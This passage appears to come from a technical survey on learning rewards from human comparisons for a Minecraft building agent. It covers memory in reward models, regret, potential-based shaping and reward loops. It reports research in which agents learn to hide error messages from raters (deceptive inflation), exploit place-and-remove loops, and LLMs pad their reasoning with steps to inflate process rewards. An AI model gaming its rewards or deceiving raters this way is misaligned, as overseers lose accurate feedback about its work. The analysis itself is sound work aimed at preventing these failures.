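Predicting the return of a whole episode accurately doesn't guarantee accurate rewards for its steps. An older design predicts the return from the memory alone and scores each step by how much that prediction changes. On Lunar Lander, it predicted returns slightly better than the best design, but its step rewards were far less accurate, and agents trained on them almost never learned to hover. A reward model for a building agent could likewise predict raters' verdicts on finished houses very well and still reward the wrong blocks.

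The agent needs the memory too. If its reward depends on whether it holds the key but its observations don't show this, it can't learn to fetch the key first. Early and colleagues therefore passed the memory, h, to the agent along with the state. Agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and better on Timer and Lunar Lander. Agents given the true reward but no hidden information did poorly.

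These tests were very different from Minecraft. A program computed the labels, although the best design also performed well when the researchers swapped some of them to imitate human error. Episodes lasted 100 steps, or 500 for Lunar Lander, while the average BASALT house took about 7,800. The state was a few exact numbers, with no images. The researchers also limited h to two numbers because they knew in advance that two were enough, whereas nobody knows how many are needed to describe a half-built house.

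### Attention over a clip

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real human answers and kept the usual comparisons of clips. Their reward model is a transformer, which scores each step after looking back over the earlier steps of the clip. It also gives each step a weight, based on the whole clip, for how much that step mattered to the rater's choice. A weighted sum replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula:

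$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\, \hat r^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^0_t\, \hat r^0_t}$$

If every weight were 1 and every reward depended only on the current step, this would be the 2017 formula. When the agent trains, the model takes the agent's most recent steps, as many as a clip contains, and outputs the reward for the latest one without using the weights.

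The researchers compared the clips themselves, answering 100 to 1,000 questions per task, which took ten minutes or less for most tasks. They then fitted three kinds of reward model to the same answers and used them to train agents from fixed recordings of behaviour. In the table, the maze, hopping and walking scores measure performance on the true task, where an expert scores about 100, and the robot-arm scores are success rates.

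| Tasks | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory helped most in the mazes, where raters cared about which way the robot was heading. It also mattered for teaching the Hopper robot a double backflip, which, unlike a single backflip, needs a reward that depends on how many times the robot has already turned. With 300 human answers, Hopper learned the double backflip using the transformer as the reward model, but training with the reward model without memory failed.

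However, the transformer's memory is only as long as the clip. This is enough to count two rotations within one jump, but not to account for a doorway that the agent left five minutes ago. Raters would have to compare much longer clips for this method to cover a whole build.

### What memory costs in labels

Adding memory can also make results worse. Trained on the same answers, the LSTM did worse than the model without memory on the robot-arm tasks overall and on both of the larger mazes. On the hardest maze, it scored 0, compared with 5.9 for the model without memory and 19.6 for the transformer.

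A likely reason is that a model with memory can fit the same answers in many more ways. Ten yes-or-no facts about a build, such as whether the roof is on or the doorway is clear, make 1,024 combinations, more than the 900 comparisons used to train Hopper's first backflip. A network doesn't have to learn each combination separately, but it needs enough examples to learn which facts matter, and it may pick up on the wrong ones. For example, the roof usually goes on late in good builds, so the model could learn to reward whatever happens late.

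A reward model with episode-length memory also needs raters to judge whole episodes, which takes them far longer than judging clips. A trainer can reduce the number of labels needed by supplying the context in a compact form, such as a block map or a tag for the current stage of the build, so that the network doesn't have to learn to infer it.

Zolnouri and Cayci analyse another option, inferring the hidden facts from a learned model of how the environment works. The system assigns a probability to every possible hidden state and updates these probabilities, together called a belief, as observations arrive. The reward is then the average across the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. If a block is worth 1 in a wall and −1 in a doorway, and the system is 90% sure that the gap is a doorway, the reward for filling it is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

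The paper proves a limit on the error in the learned reward, and that limit has three parts. The first shrinks as people make more comparisons. The second comes from errors in the learned model of the environment, so if the system often mistakes doorways for gaps, hiring more raters won't remove the resulting error. The third comes from a technical adjustment that keeps the fitting stable.

The proof also requires the influence of past states to fade to some degree, so that early mistakes in the belief fade too. Specifically, the next states reachable from any two hidden states must overlap. Blocks in Minecraft stay where the agent puts them, so a world with a doorway and a world without one don't become alike at the next step, and the condition fails. The method might still work for building, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

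### What a choice between clips means

In place of the total reward within a clip, Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret: how far the choices in a clip fell short of the best ones available. Let V*(s) be the best return that anyone could still get from state s onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

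The Bradley-Terry formula then takes regret in place of summed reward, with less regret counting as better:

$$P_{\text{regret}}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma^2) - \text{regret}(\sigma^1)\big)$$

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When luck plays a part, they instead add up, step by step, the gap between the best action's expected return and that of the chosen action, so that a good decision with an unlucky result has no regret.

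If the only reward in a building task is 5 for the finished house, every clip from the middle of the build has a total reward of 0. The summed-reward formula therefore predicts that raters will split evenly between a clip of the agent building a wall correctly and a clip of it bricking up its doorway. If reopening the doorway will take enough time to lower the best possible return from 5 to 4, the doorway clip has a regret of 1. The wall clip has a regret of 0, so the regret formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it.

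To see which formula fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught volunteers a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns a reward of 50, hitting a sheep carries a penalty of 50, and each move carries a small penalty. The volunteers then compared clips that were each three moves long. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average loss (lower is better) was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret.

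Regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward, but neither formula predicts individual choices well. Regret's loss of 0.57 means that it gives a typical choice a probability of about 56%, against 54% for summed reward. A more flexible formula did slightly better, with a loss of 0.55. In that formula, how good the situation was at the end of the clip counted 0.94 times as much as the reward within the clip, while how good it was at the start counted against the clip only 0.53 times as much. Regret would give all three the same weight, so people partly credited the agent for a good situation that it had started with. A rater of building clips might do the same, and prefer an agent standing idle in a good half-built house to one idle beside a bad one.

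Clip length changes how much the choice of formula matters. In simulations with clips of 1 to 20 steps, each formula was used both to generate the answers and to learn from them. The regret formula generally did better on short clips, and the two were about equal at 20 steps. A longer clip shows more of the consequences of the actions in it, so the rater has less to foresee. The formulas are identical if two clips start from the same state and run to the end of the episode, and actions have predictable results. The BASALT raters compared whole builds that began in the same spot, which is close to this case.

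Regret also avoids a problem with episodes that the agent can end. Comparisons of equal-length clips can't detect a constant added to every step's reward, but that constant can change when the agent chooses to stop. The BASALT agent decides when its house is finished. If errors add 0.01 to every step's reward, an agent that finishes after 7,800 steps can earn another 66 by waiting until the limit of 14,400, even though the house itself is worth only 5. In the van game, the summed-reward formula learned a reward from the first 1,437 human answers that led to behaviour worse than random moves, while regret led to nearly perfect behaviour from the same answers. Both formulas did well after the researchers added comparisons with clips that ended early and set the reward after the end of an episode to 0.

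Regret is hard to compute because it requires the best achievable return from every state, under every reward tried during fitting. Knox and colleagues could approximate this on a small grid. For a house in Minecraft, nobody knows the best achievable return, and raters may not recognise the best next step either.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Trainers may be able to keep using the 2017 formula, which assumes people choose by summed reward, even if people choose by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fitted network then learns the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is the expected return from an action minus the expected return from the best action in the same state, so the best action scores 0 and every other action scores less.

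In the ideal case, using the advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because no plan can total more than 0 and an agent reaches 0 by taking the best action every time. The discount factor also stops mattering. That would help greatly in building, where discounting nearly wipes out a reward given at the end. With an advantage, the agent gets the penalty for a misplaced block immediately. In tests on small grid worlds, agents learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward. This may partly explain why the 2017 method works so well despite its doubtful account of human choice.

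A network only approximates the advantage, though, and its best score in a state may be slightly above or below 0. These errors are dangerous in loops, which are sequences of steps that end where they began, such as placing a block and removing it. If any loop has a positive total, the agent does best by repeating it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent always does best by ending the episode, even in a task where it should carry on. Adding clips that run past the end of an episode moved the best scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

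Knox and colleagues prefer to skip reinforcement learning and have the agent take whichever action has the highest learned advantage. This was simpler and often worked better on their grids. It doesn't reduce the need for context, because the advantage of placing a block depends on everything that affects the rest of the build, including where the doorway is. If raters do judge by regret, the reward model needs more information about the house than it would to add up rewards within a clip.

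### When raters see only part of the build

Regret assumes that raters understand the situation, but raters of building clips often can't see it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest. Such a rater has a belief B, which gives the probability of each possible course of events s given what they observed, o. They choose by the return they expect under that belief:

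$$P[o \succ o'] = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim B(\cdot|o)}[G(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim B(\cdot|o')}[G(s)]\big)\Big)$$

where G(s) is the true return and β sets how consistent the rater is.

Suppose raters see only the front of a house and think there is an 80% chance that it has a back wall. If a house is worth 5 with the wall and 1 without it, they value this one at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2, whether or not the wall is there. An agent trained on their answers gets no extra reward for building the wall, and can spend the time decorating the front.

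Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent looks better to raters than the truly best policy does, and they overestimate its value more. The opposite failure is overjustification, where the agent gives up some real value so that raters will underestimate it less. For example, an honest builder might stop work early to give raters a long tour of the back wall. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to raters but isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures, provided the truly best policy doesn't also look best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to raters.

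In the paper's examples, an agent installs software and raters read its log. If raters aren't suspicious enough of a log with no errors, the agent learns to hide error messages. If they are too suspicious, it learns to produce needlessly long logs.

Giving only the reward model more context doesn't solve this, and may make it worse. Suppose its memory covers the whole episode, so it can tell that the back wall is missing, but the raters saw only the front. Training on their answers then teaches it that the missing wall doesn't matter. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) recommends training the reward model only on what the raters saw, at least where the model can't infer more from that view than they can. This keeps the model from learning that people don't care about things they never saw. For a builder, it would be better to give the raters and the reward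 model the same extra context, such as a view of the site before the clip and a map of the surrounding blocks.

Another approach is to estimate what the raters believed and account for those beliefs when fitting the reward. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small cases with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Their method found the best policy in three cases, one of them by luck, while the standard method found it in none.

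Even knowing the raters' beliefs perfectly may not be enough to work out what they value. In the house example, their answers reveal only the 4.2. That fits a house worth 5 with the back wall and 1 without it, but it also fits a house worth 4 with the wall and 5 without it. An agent trained on the second pair of values would leave the wall out on purpose. Raters who see only the fronts of houses can't provide the information needed to distinguish the two pairs, however many comparisons they make. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements from partial views with a few expensive ones from full views. In this example, it would be enough for some of the raters to see the back of the house.

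## Keeping the reward model from paying for steps that undo each other

If the reward for placing a block is larger than the penalty for removing it, an agent may get the most reward by repeating the two steps without making progress on its house. Giving the reward model more context doesn't always prevent this, because each step can get a reasonable score on its own while the two scores add up to a positive total.

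### How sensible answers create a paying loop

Suppose raters compare short clips of an agent building with clips of it standing idle, and idling has a reward of 0. If 38% of raters prefer a clip of the agent setting a plank crookedly, perhaps because at least something is happening, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that step a reward of ln(0.38/0.62), or −0.49. If 73% prefer a clip of the agent removing a crooked plank, the removal gets ln(0.73/0.27), or 0.99. An agent that sets a plank crookedly and then removes it gains a total of 0.50, and it can immediately repeat both steps.

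These answers are all reasonable, but no rater judged the mistake and the repair together, so the two numbers won't necessarily cancel. They would cancel only if the share of raters who prefer idling to the mistake happened to equal the share who prefer the repair to idling.

Missing context can increase the total reward for repeatedly placing and removing a block. A reward model that can't distinguish a crooked block from a good one gives both the same average reward, which may well be positive. Removing a block also gets an average reward, which is positive if the agent has mostly removed its own mistakes so far. The agent is then rewarded both for placing a crooked block and for removing it.

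Raters can catch a fast loop. If a 1.7-second clip shows the agent placing and removing the same block, most raters would presumably prefer almost any other clip, and their answers then lower the total reward for the two steps. They can't catch a slow loop this way, because no single clip shows both the work and its undoing. If the agent spends a minute putting up a wall and another minute taking it down, raters may approve of each clip they see.

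### What the loop is worth

Even a reward model that penalises removal can make the loop the agent's best plan. As an illustration, let placing a block earn 1 and removing it cost 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent places and removes a block on alternate steps forever, its return is

$$\frac{1 - 0.99 \times 0.3}{1 - 0.99^2} = \frac{0.703}{0.0199} \approx 35.3$$

The top of the fraction is the reward from one round, and the bottom accounts for repeating it every two steps.

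An honest builder places 60 blocks, one every ten steps, and gets an extra 10 with the last block for completing the house. Its return is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{59} 0.99^{10k} + 10 \times 0.99^{590} \approx 10.43 + 0.03 \approx 10.5$$

The loop returns more than three times as much as the honest build. Raising the completion bonus is a poor remedy, because discounting shrinks the bonus of 10 to 0.03 at the start of the build. The bonus would have to be about 9,400 for the honest build to return more than the loop.

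But the result depends on speed. Breaking a block in Minecraft usually takes longer than one step, and people building BASALT houses placed a block only about once every 43 steps. The next table uses the same rewards at different speeds.

| Behaviour | Return at a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Place and remove on alternate steps | 35.3 |
| Place and remove once a second (20 steps a round) | 4.0 |
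| Build 60 blocks, one every 10 steps, then collect 10 | 10.5 |
| Build 180 blocks, one every 43 steps, then collect 10 | 2.8 |

A slow loop of steps that undo each other earns less reward than a fast builder, but more than a builder working at human speed. The agent doesn't have to plan the loop. If it finds the loop by chance, ordinary reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat it.

Long tasks need a discount factor closer to 1, which makes loops more attractive. At 0.999, the fast loop returns about 350 and the 60-block build about 51, so the loop's return grows from three times the build's to about seven times.

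A trainer could raise the penalty for removing a block. With a discount factor of 0.99, any penalty above about 1.01 makes the loop of placing and removing a block lose reward. But a flat penalty also applies when the agent removes a block it should never have placed, so the agent would learn to leave its mistakes in place. The penalty for removing a block should match the value that block added to the house, which may be large, zero or negative.

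### The constant that comparisons leave open

The example counted idling as 0, but comparisons of equal-length clips don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale. If every step's reward includes a positive constant, the agent gets extra reward for going round a loop or standing beside a finished house. A negative constant encourages it to stop early and leave the house unfinished.

Trainers usually choose the constant by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to a mean of zero. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did the same every 100,000 steps in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), using the mean of all the clips that raters had compared. The reward for idling therefore depends on what the other clips show. If half the steps are idle, worth 0, and half do damage, worth −1, the mean is −0.5, so idling earns +0.5 after the shift.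 If half are idle and half are good building worth +1, idling earns −0.5. A builder trained this way could learn to idle early in training, when most behaviour is bad, and to quit tasks early once most behaviour is good.

The 2017 experiments avoided this problem because the agent could not change the length of an episode. Robot simulations normally stop when the robot falls over, but Christiano and colleagues replaced that rule with a penalty. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game from the agent, so play looked like one endless episode. They made these changes because the end of an episode can reveal what the task is about, even to an agent that gets no reward. The changes also made the constant harmless, since every policy received it for the same number of steps.

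A trainer could do this with a builder by running every episode for the full 14,400 steps. That removes the reward for delay, but a pair of steps that undo each other still earns more than standing idle. Fixed-length episodes can also cause new problems. In the submarine game Seaquest, where the player must come up for air, the agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to resurface. The researchers attributed this to the missing episode boundaries, because the extra time for shooting enemies was worth more than the small penalty for losing the game. Alternatively, the trainer can keep episodes that end and add comparisons with clips that stop early, as Knox and colleagues did in the van game.

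### Paying for the change in a potential

Suppose a number Φ(s), called the potential, says how good or how far along the build is in state s. If the agent moves from state s to state s′, it gets

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of its ordinary reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

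The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over T steps, the discounted total of these payments is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When F is summed over an episode, the potential of each state between the first and last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the potential counts as 0 when the episode ends, the total is always −Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect this total, because it depends only on where the episode started. Two policies whose returns differed by 3 before the designer added F still differ by 3.

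In a closed loop, the last state is the same as the first, so the total for one round is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀). Suppose each block in place adds 1 to the potential and the site is empty. With a discount factor of 0.99, placing a block earns 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Removing it earns 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which discounting turns into −0.99 because it comes one step later. The two cancel exactly. If ten blocks are already standing, placing and removing another one loses 0.199. (A negative potential would give a small gain per round, but the agent pays it back when the episode ends.)

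The removal penalty therefore depends on how the block affected the house. When the agent removes a block, it loses the reward it gained by placing it if the block improved the house, or regains the reward it lost if the block made the house worse. Fixing a mistake only returns the agent's total reward to what it was before the mistake.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environments, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that leave the best policies unchanged.

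### A hint or the whole reward

The guarantee applies to adding F to another reward, R, but it doesn't ensure that R is any good. For a builder, R might be a score that raters give the finished house, with F providing guidance along the way. If discounting shrinks the final score to almost nothing, F doesn't restore it, because adding F doesn't change which policy is best under R.

A trainer who has only a learned potential may want to use its changes as the whole reward. The last state must then keep its potential, because setting it to zero would give every policy the same return. The intermediate potentials cancel in the sum, leaving a return of γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so the agent is in effect rewarded once, at the end, for the state of the house.

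In a long task, this favours stopping early. In the previous section's example, walls alone are worth 1 and a house with walls and a roof is worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.999, finishing the walls after 1,000 steps returns 0.37, while finishing the house after 7,800 steps returns 0.002, so the best plan is to put up the walls and end the episode.

Leaving out the γ and rewarding the agent with the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) works better here. The agent now gets the full value of each improvement when it makes it, and the 60-block build from the example returns about 10.4 even without a bonus. Repeating the loop returns 0.5 rather than zero, because the agent gets each gain one step before the loss, but this is still far less than the return from building. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team rewarded its agents with a similar plain difference.

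Potentials don't necessarily speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares them with ordinary added rewards on a simulated humanoid robot and finds that learning was only marginally faster. The potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to scaling, which would be useful for a reward model because training on comparisons doesn't set the scale of its output.

### How a loop can come back

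The potential may be wrong. If its changes are added to a sound reward, a wrong potential misleads the agent and may slow its learning, but the best policy stays the same. If its changes are the whole reward, the agent builds whatever has the highest potential. For example, if a learned potential gives 6 to a sealed box and 5 to a house with a door, the agent will build sealed boxes. The cancelling sum doesn't prevent this because it only removes the reward for loops.

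A potential computed from the whole history can also reward loops, because it can differ between two moments when the world is exactly the same. Suppose the network has learned to count block placements because good builds contain many of them. An agent that repeatedly places and removes the same block then raises the potential each round and earns the difference. The builder needs a potential that takes into account where the doorway was but doesn't grow just because the agent has taken more actions. One test is to run recorded loops through the network and check that its output returns to its starting value.

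Refitting the network during an episode causes a smaller error. If refitting changes the potential of a half-built wall from 3 to 4 after the agent reaches that state but before it leaves, the two terms no longer cancel. Keeping the network fixed until the episode ends avoids this.

A more tempting mistake is to reward progress without punishing setbacks, to encourage the agent to experiment. Placing a block then earns 1 and removing it loses nothing, so the loop returns 50, more than in the original example. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults in hand-written reward functions to rewards that don't come from a potential. In one case, a simulated bicycle earned reward for getting closer to its goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it did better by riding in circles. Brown University (2024) teaches a similar case in which an added reward for getting the ball lets a robot footballer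 collect more from repeated touches than from scoring.

A safer way to allow setbacks without penalizing them is to reward only progress beyond the previous best. If M is the highest potential so far in the episode, the agent gets a reward of Φ(s′) − M when that is positive and zero otherwise. It can then tear down a crooked wall without a penalty, but rebuilding the wall earns no reward until the potential exceeds M. The table compares the rules on a loop that raises the potential from 0 to 1 and then lowers it back to 0, with a discount factor of 0.99.

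| Rule | Placing | Removing | Return from looping forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scores | +1 | −0.3 | 35.3 |
| Gains only | +1 | 0 | 50.3 |
| Plain change in potential | +1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | +0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| New best only | +1 the first time, then 0 | 0 | 1 |

Rewarding new bests has three drawbacks. The agent loses no reward if it wrecks the house after reaching a best, so raters still have to judge the final result. The agent also needs to observe M, because otherwise the same action in the same situation gets different rewards for reasons the agent can't see. Finally, taking a maximum favors overestimates. If the learned potential has independent random errors at each of 14,400 steps, the largest error in the episode will typically be almost four standard deviations above zero. An agent could then get more reward by looking at its house from thousands of angles than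 by adding a window.

### People reward the right move

Experiments on human teaching show that when people give the rewards, an agent can often keep gaining reward by repeating a loop of actions. Knox and Stone (2015) call this the positive circuits problem in *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*. They used records of earlier experiments in which 46 trainers watched an agent and pressed one key for reward and another for punishment. Of these trainers, 27 taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 taught a simulated car to climb out of a valley. All but one gave more reward than punishment, and the exception gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but their trainers still mostly rewarded them.

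Knox and Stone then used each of the 19 reward models learned from the car's trainers to train new agents with different discount factors. With a discount factor of 1, the car never reached the top under any of the 19 models, which is the worst possible performance. At 0.99, it never reached the top under 18 of them. The researchers watched agents trained with five of the models, and each agent kept going round the same circuit. As the discount factor rose, the agents generally collected more predicted reward and did worse at the task.

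These trainers had originally taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward, which may have affected how they used the keys. To avoid this, a second experiment had people train a simulated robot whose discount factor stayed fixed throughout. The robot had to find its way to water through a grid of 30 cells. Success still fell as the discount factor rose across trainers, and 86.6% of the trainers created at least one positive circuit.

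One explanation, from Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, is that people use reward to tell the learner that a move was right, and expect the learner to work out the task from that. In the paper's example, an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house and nothing for steps back. A dog that wants biscuits learns to walk back and forth and never goes in. The "place +1, remove 0" rule likewise rewards a builder for placing and removing the same piece over and over.

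One experiment resembles the judging of short clips. In it, 39 people each saw 24 single moves on a three-by-three grid and responded to each on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. A different dog made each move, so nobody could take a dog's earlier moves into account. The responses of 36 people contained at least one loop of moves with a positive total, even by their own account of which rewards and punishments a dog would accept together. About two fifths of the 39 rewarded any step onto the path, including steps in the wrong direction, much as a rater of building clips might approve of every tidy-looking block.

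Letting people follow one learner over time helped only slowly. In another experiment, people taught a single dog without knowing that its behaviour improved on a fixed schedule. On the eighth day, the dog still earned a positive total reward for walking a six-step loop. In a longer version, after the dog had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, the loop's average total was no longer clearly above zero, but people were still rewarding the steps along the way.

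One obvious response is to make the agent short-sighted by giving it a small discount factor, but this doesn't suit a builder well. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) recruited 791 people to teach simulated dogs to walk home along a row of four tiles. People taught fairly well when the dog had a small discount factor. But a short-sighted builder won't level a site to prepare for walls unless raters score the levelling itself correctly. Knox and Stone point out that a trainer in this position has to micromanage the agent.

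The other response is to make the task continuous, so that the agent can keep earning reward after it finishes. When Knox and Stone moved the robot back to the start each time it reached the water, a discount factor of 0.99 worked well. Similarly, a builder could start a new village straight after each house. But Knox and Stone's agent kept re-planning over all 30 cells. When updates were concentrated on cells near the agent, as in most reinforcement learning algorithms, performance fell again, apparently because people's rewards were so positive. An agent in Minecraft can't plan over every possible state of the world, so it would be closer to the case where performance fell.

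All this evidence comes from people who reward or punish single moves. Raters who compare clips have to rank one below the other, so being generous overall doesn't directly affect the fitted rewards. But raters who prefer whichever clip shows the right move still show which moves are right, and the fitting procedure still turns their answers into rewards to be added up. If the fitted numbers behave like regret instead, the loops mostly lose reward, apart from the errors described in the previous section.

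### Loops in Minecraft and Atari

One Minecraft reward could be earned repeatedly by undoing and redoing a step, though programmers wrote that reward by hand. MineRL's diamond task rewards the agent for items it needs on the way to a diamond, including 32 for a furnace. A user of version 0.2.4 found that the software gave the furnace reward every time the number of furnaces in the inventory went from 0 to 1. The agent could therefore earn another 32 each time it placed the furnace and broke it to pick it up again. It could also earn the log reward again by crafting its only log into planks and then chopping another tree.

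That reward gave credit for gains but subtracted nothing for losses. The task's documentation described a rule that would have prevented the loop by rewarding the agent only the first time it got each item, which is a simple form of rewarding new bests. The rule is easy to state for a list of items, but for a house, someone first has to decide what counts as an item.

The furnace case shows that Minecraft has pairs of actions that undo each other, and that even a short, hand-written reward function can reward them. It involved no reward model, and a person found the loop by playing. The loop is a predicted risk for a Minecraft builder whose reward is learned from people, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which such a builder places and removes blocks for reward.

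Atari agents with learned rewards have come closer to being rewarded for steps that undo each other. Christiano and colleagues attributed the endless Pong volleys described earlier to a reward model that had captured only part of the game. These volleys are loops that get the agent nowhere, but no step in them undoes another, and the fault appeared after the comparisons had stopped.

Ibarz and colleagues saw agents get stuck in loops while people were still giving feedback. The researchers had told contractors to judge only what was visible in each clip, and the contractors preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The researchers had hoped these preferences would encourage exploration, but the preferences instead created "reward pits", places where the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour. People rating a building agent might create the same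 problem by favouring clips in which it walks purposefully towards the village.

In Pong and Breakout, the same contractors gave priority to hitting the ball over scoring points. Sometimes the agent then did better by letting the ball drop, because play restarted with an easy hit. This is the closest published case to placing and removing a block, since the agent accepts a loss to repeat a step that earns reward. The behavior arose from training on human comparisons of 1.7-second clips, a method a trainer might also use for building. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when it was frozen, but they collected thousands of fresh human judgments and used games in which a loop takes seconds.

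### Padding in written reasoning

Language models that learn to solve mathematics problems step by step can run into the same difficulty. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, and reinforcement learning adds up the scores. If a correct ten-step solution gets 0.9 per step, its total is 9. Adding ten correct lines that restate what is already known, also scored at 0.9 each, raises the total to 18. Like placing and removing a block, this padding increases the reward without advancing the work, although it doesn't undo any earlier step.

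Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* that models earned high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that some ended up worse than models trained only on whether the final answer was right. They tried two remedies, both of which limit the total reward a solution can earn.

One method, called Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. No step can then earn a positive reward, so adding unnecessary steps never raises the total. In effect, Clip sets the undetermined constant so that the highest possible reward is zero. A building agent trained this way could not gain reward by repeating steps that undo each other, but it would have a reason to end the episode at once unless the finished house earned a large separate reward.

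The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are summed from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, as they do in the sum of potential changes. Only that step's own score remains, so extra steps later on add nothing. But the agent also no longer gains from high scores further ahead, so each score has to reflect how the step will affect the rest of the solution. Scoring the placement of a block this way again requires all the context discussed earlier.

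*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method that values a solution by the lowest score among its remaining steps instead of by their sum. If the steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the value at the start is 0.8, and adding more steps scored 0.9 doesn't change it. In the paper's experiments, training on the sum collapsed early, while training on the minimum performed comparably to training on checked answers. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems further reduced exploitation of the reward model.

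Scoring an attempt by the minimum of its step scores makes sense for a proof, where one false step invalidates the conclusion. It fits building less well, because a builder can completely repair a crooked wall. A build with one early mistake would keep that step's low score even if the agent fixed the mistake a minute later, and the agent would get no credit for the repair. Rewarding the change in a potential handles this case correctly, as long as the potential gives the repaired house the same value as one that never had the fault.

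## Splitting the build into parts that can be judged

A potential requires a number for how far along the house is, and dividing the build into parts is one way to get it. The village house divides fairly naturally into six parts: choosing a site, picking suitable blocks, raising the walls, laying the roof, fitting a door and clearing up. Raters answer a separate question about each part. Software records which parts are finished, and the agent and the reward model receive this record along with the picture.

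In a build of average length, each part would take about 65 seconds, or 1,300 steps. With a discount factor of 0.999, the reward for finishing a part keeps 27% of its value when discounted back to the part's first step, far more than a reward for the finished house keeps at the start of the build. Raters also give more answers for the same viewing time. When they compare two builds part by part, they give six answers that each cover about 2,600 steps, instead of one that covers 15,600.

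### Comparing like with like

If a rater compares a clip of levelling with a clip of roofing, the answer mostly reflects which stage the rater values more. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) calls this stage misalignment. In its study, people compared pairs of 20-step clips from expert recordings of a robot arm opening a window, and they clearly preferred clips from later in the recording. A builder trained on such answers could learn that roofing is better than levelling and start on the roof too early.

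STAIR picks pairs of clips from the same stage without anyone naming the stages. It trains a network to estimate the distance between two states, based on how easily the agent can get from one to the other with its current policy. States that the agent moves between easily count as the same stage. For two clips, the method averages four of these distances, from the start and end of one clip to the start and end of the other. It then favours pairs that are close together and on which several reward models disagree.

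On a door-opening task with 2,000 comparisons, agents trained this way succeeded 78% of the time, against 29% for PEBBLE. With 10,000 comparisons, the success rates were 100% and 93%, so the method helps most when there are few comparisons. A program judged the comparisons by adding up the true reward, so these results don't measure any benefit from asking people easier questions.

Comparing clips only within the same stage would cause a different problem, because the raters' answers would not determine how to score one stage relative to another. For example, adding a constant to the reward for every wall clip would not change which wall clips score higher than others. If that constant is too high, the agent earns the most reward by never finishing the walls. The trainer therefore needs some comparisons across stages, or a separate reward for completing each stage.

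### Stages named by people

The most direct way to split a job is to have people name its stages. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a two-armed robot that takes a crumpled T-shirt out of a box, flattens it, folds it and puts it in a corner. Earlier models of progress were often trained on labels based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a recording was labelled 50% done. But flattening takes a few movements with some shirts and many with others, so the same flat shirt could get any label from 20% to 80%.

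Annotators instead marked where each stage began and ended. The researchers calculated the average share of a recording that each stage k takes up, written ᾱ, and gave a frame at time t the label

$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\tau_t$$

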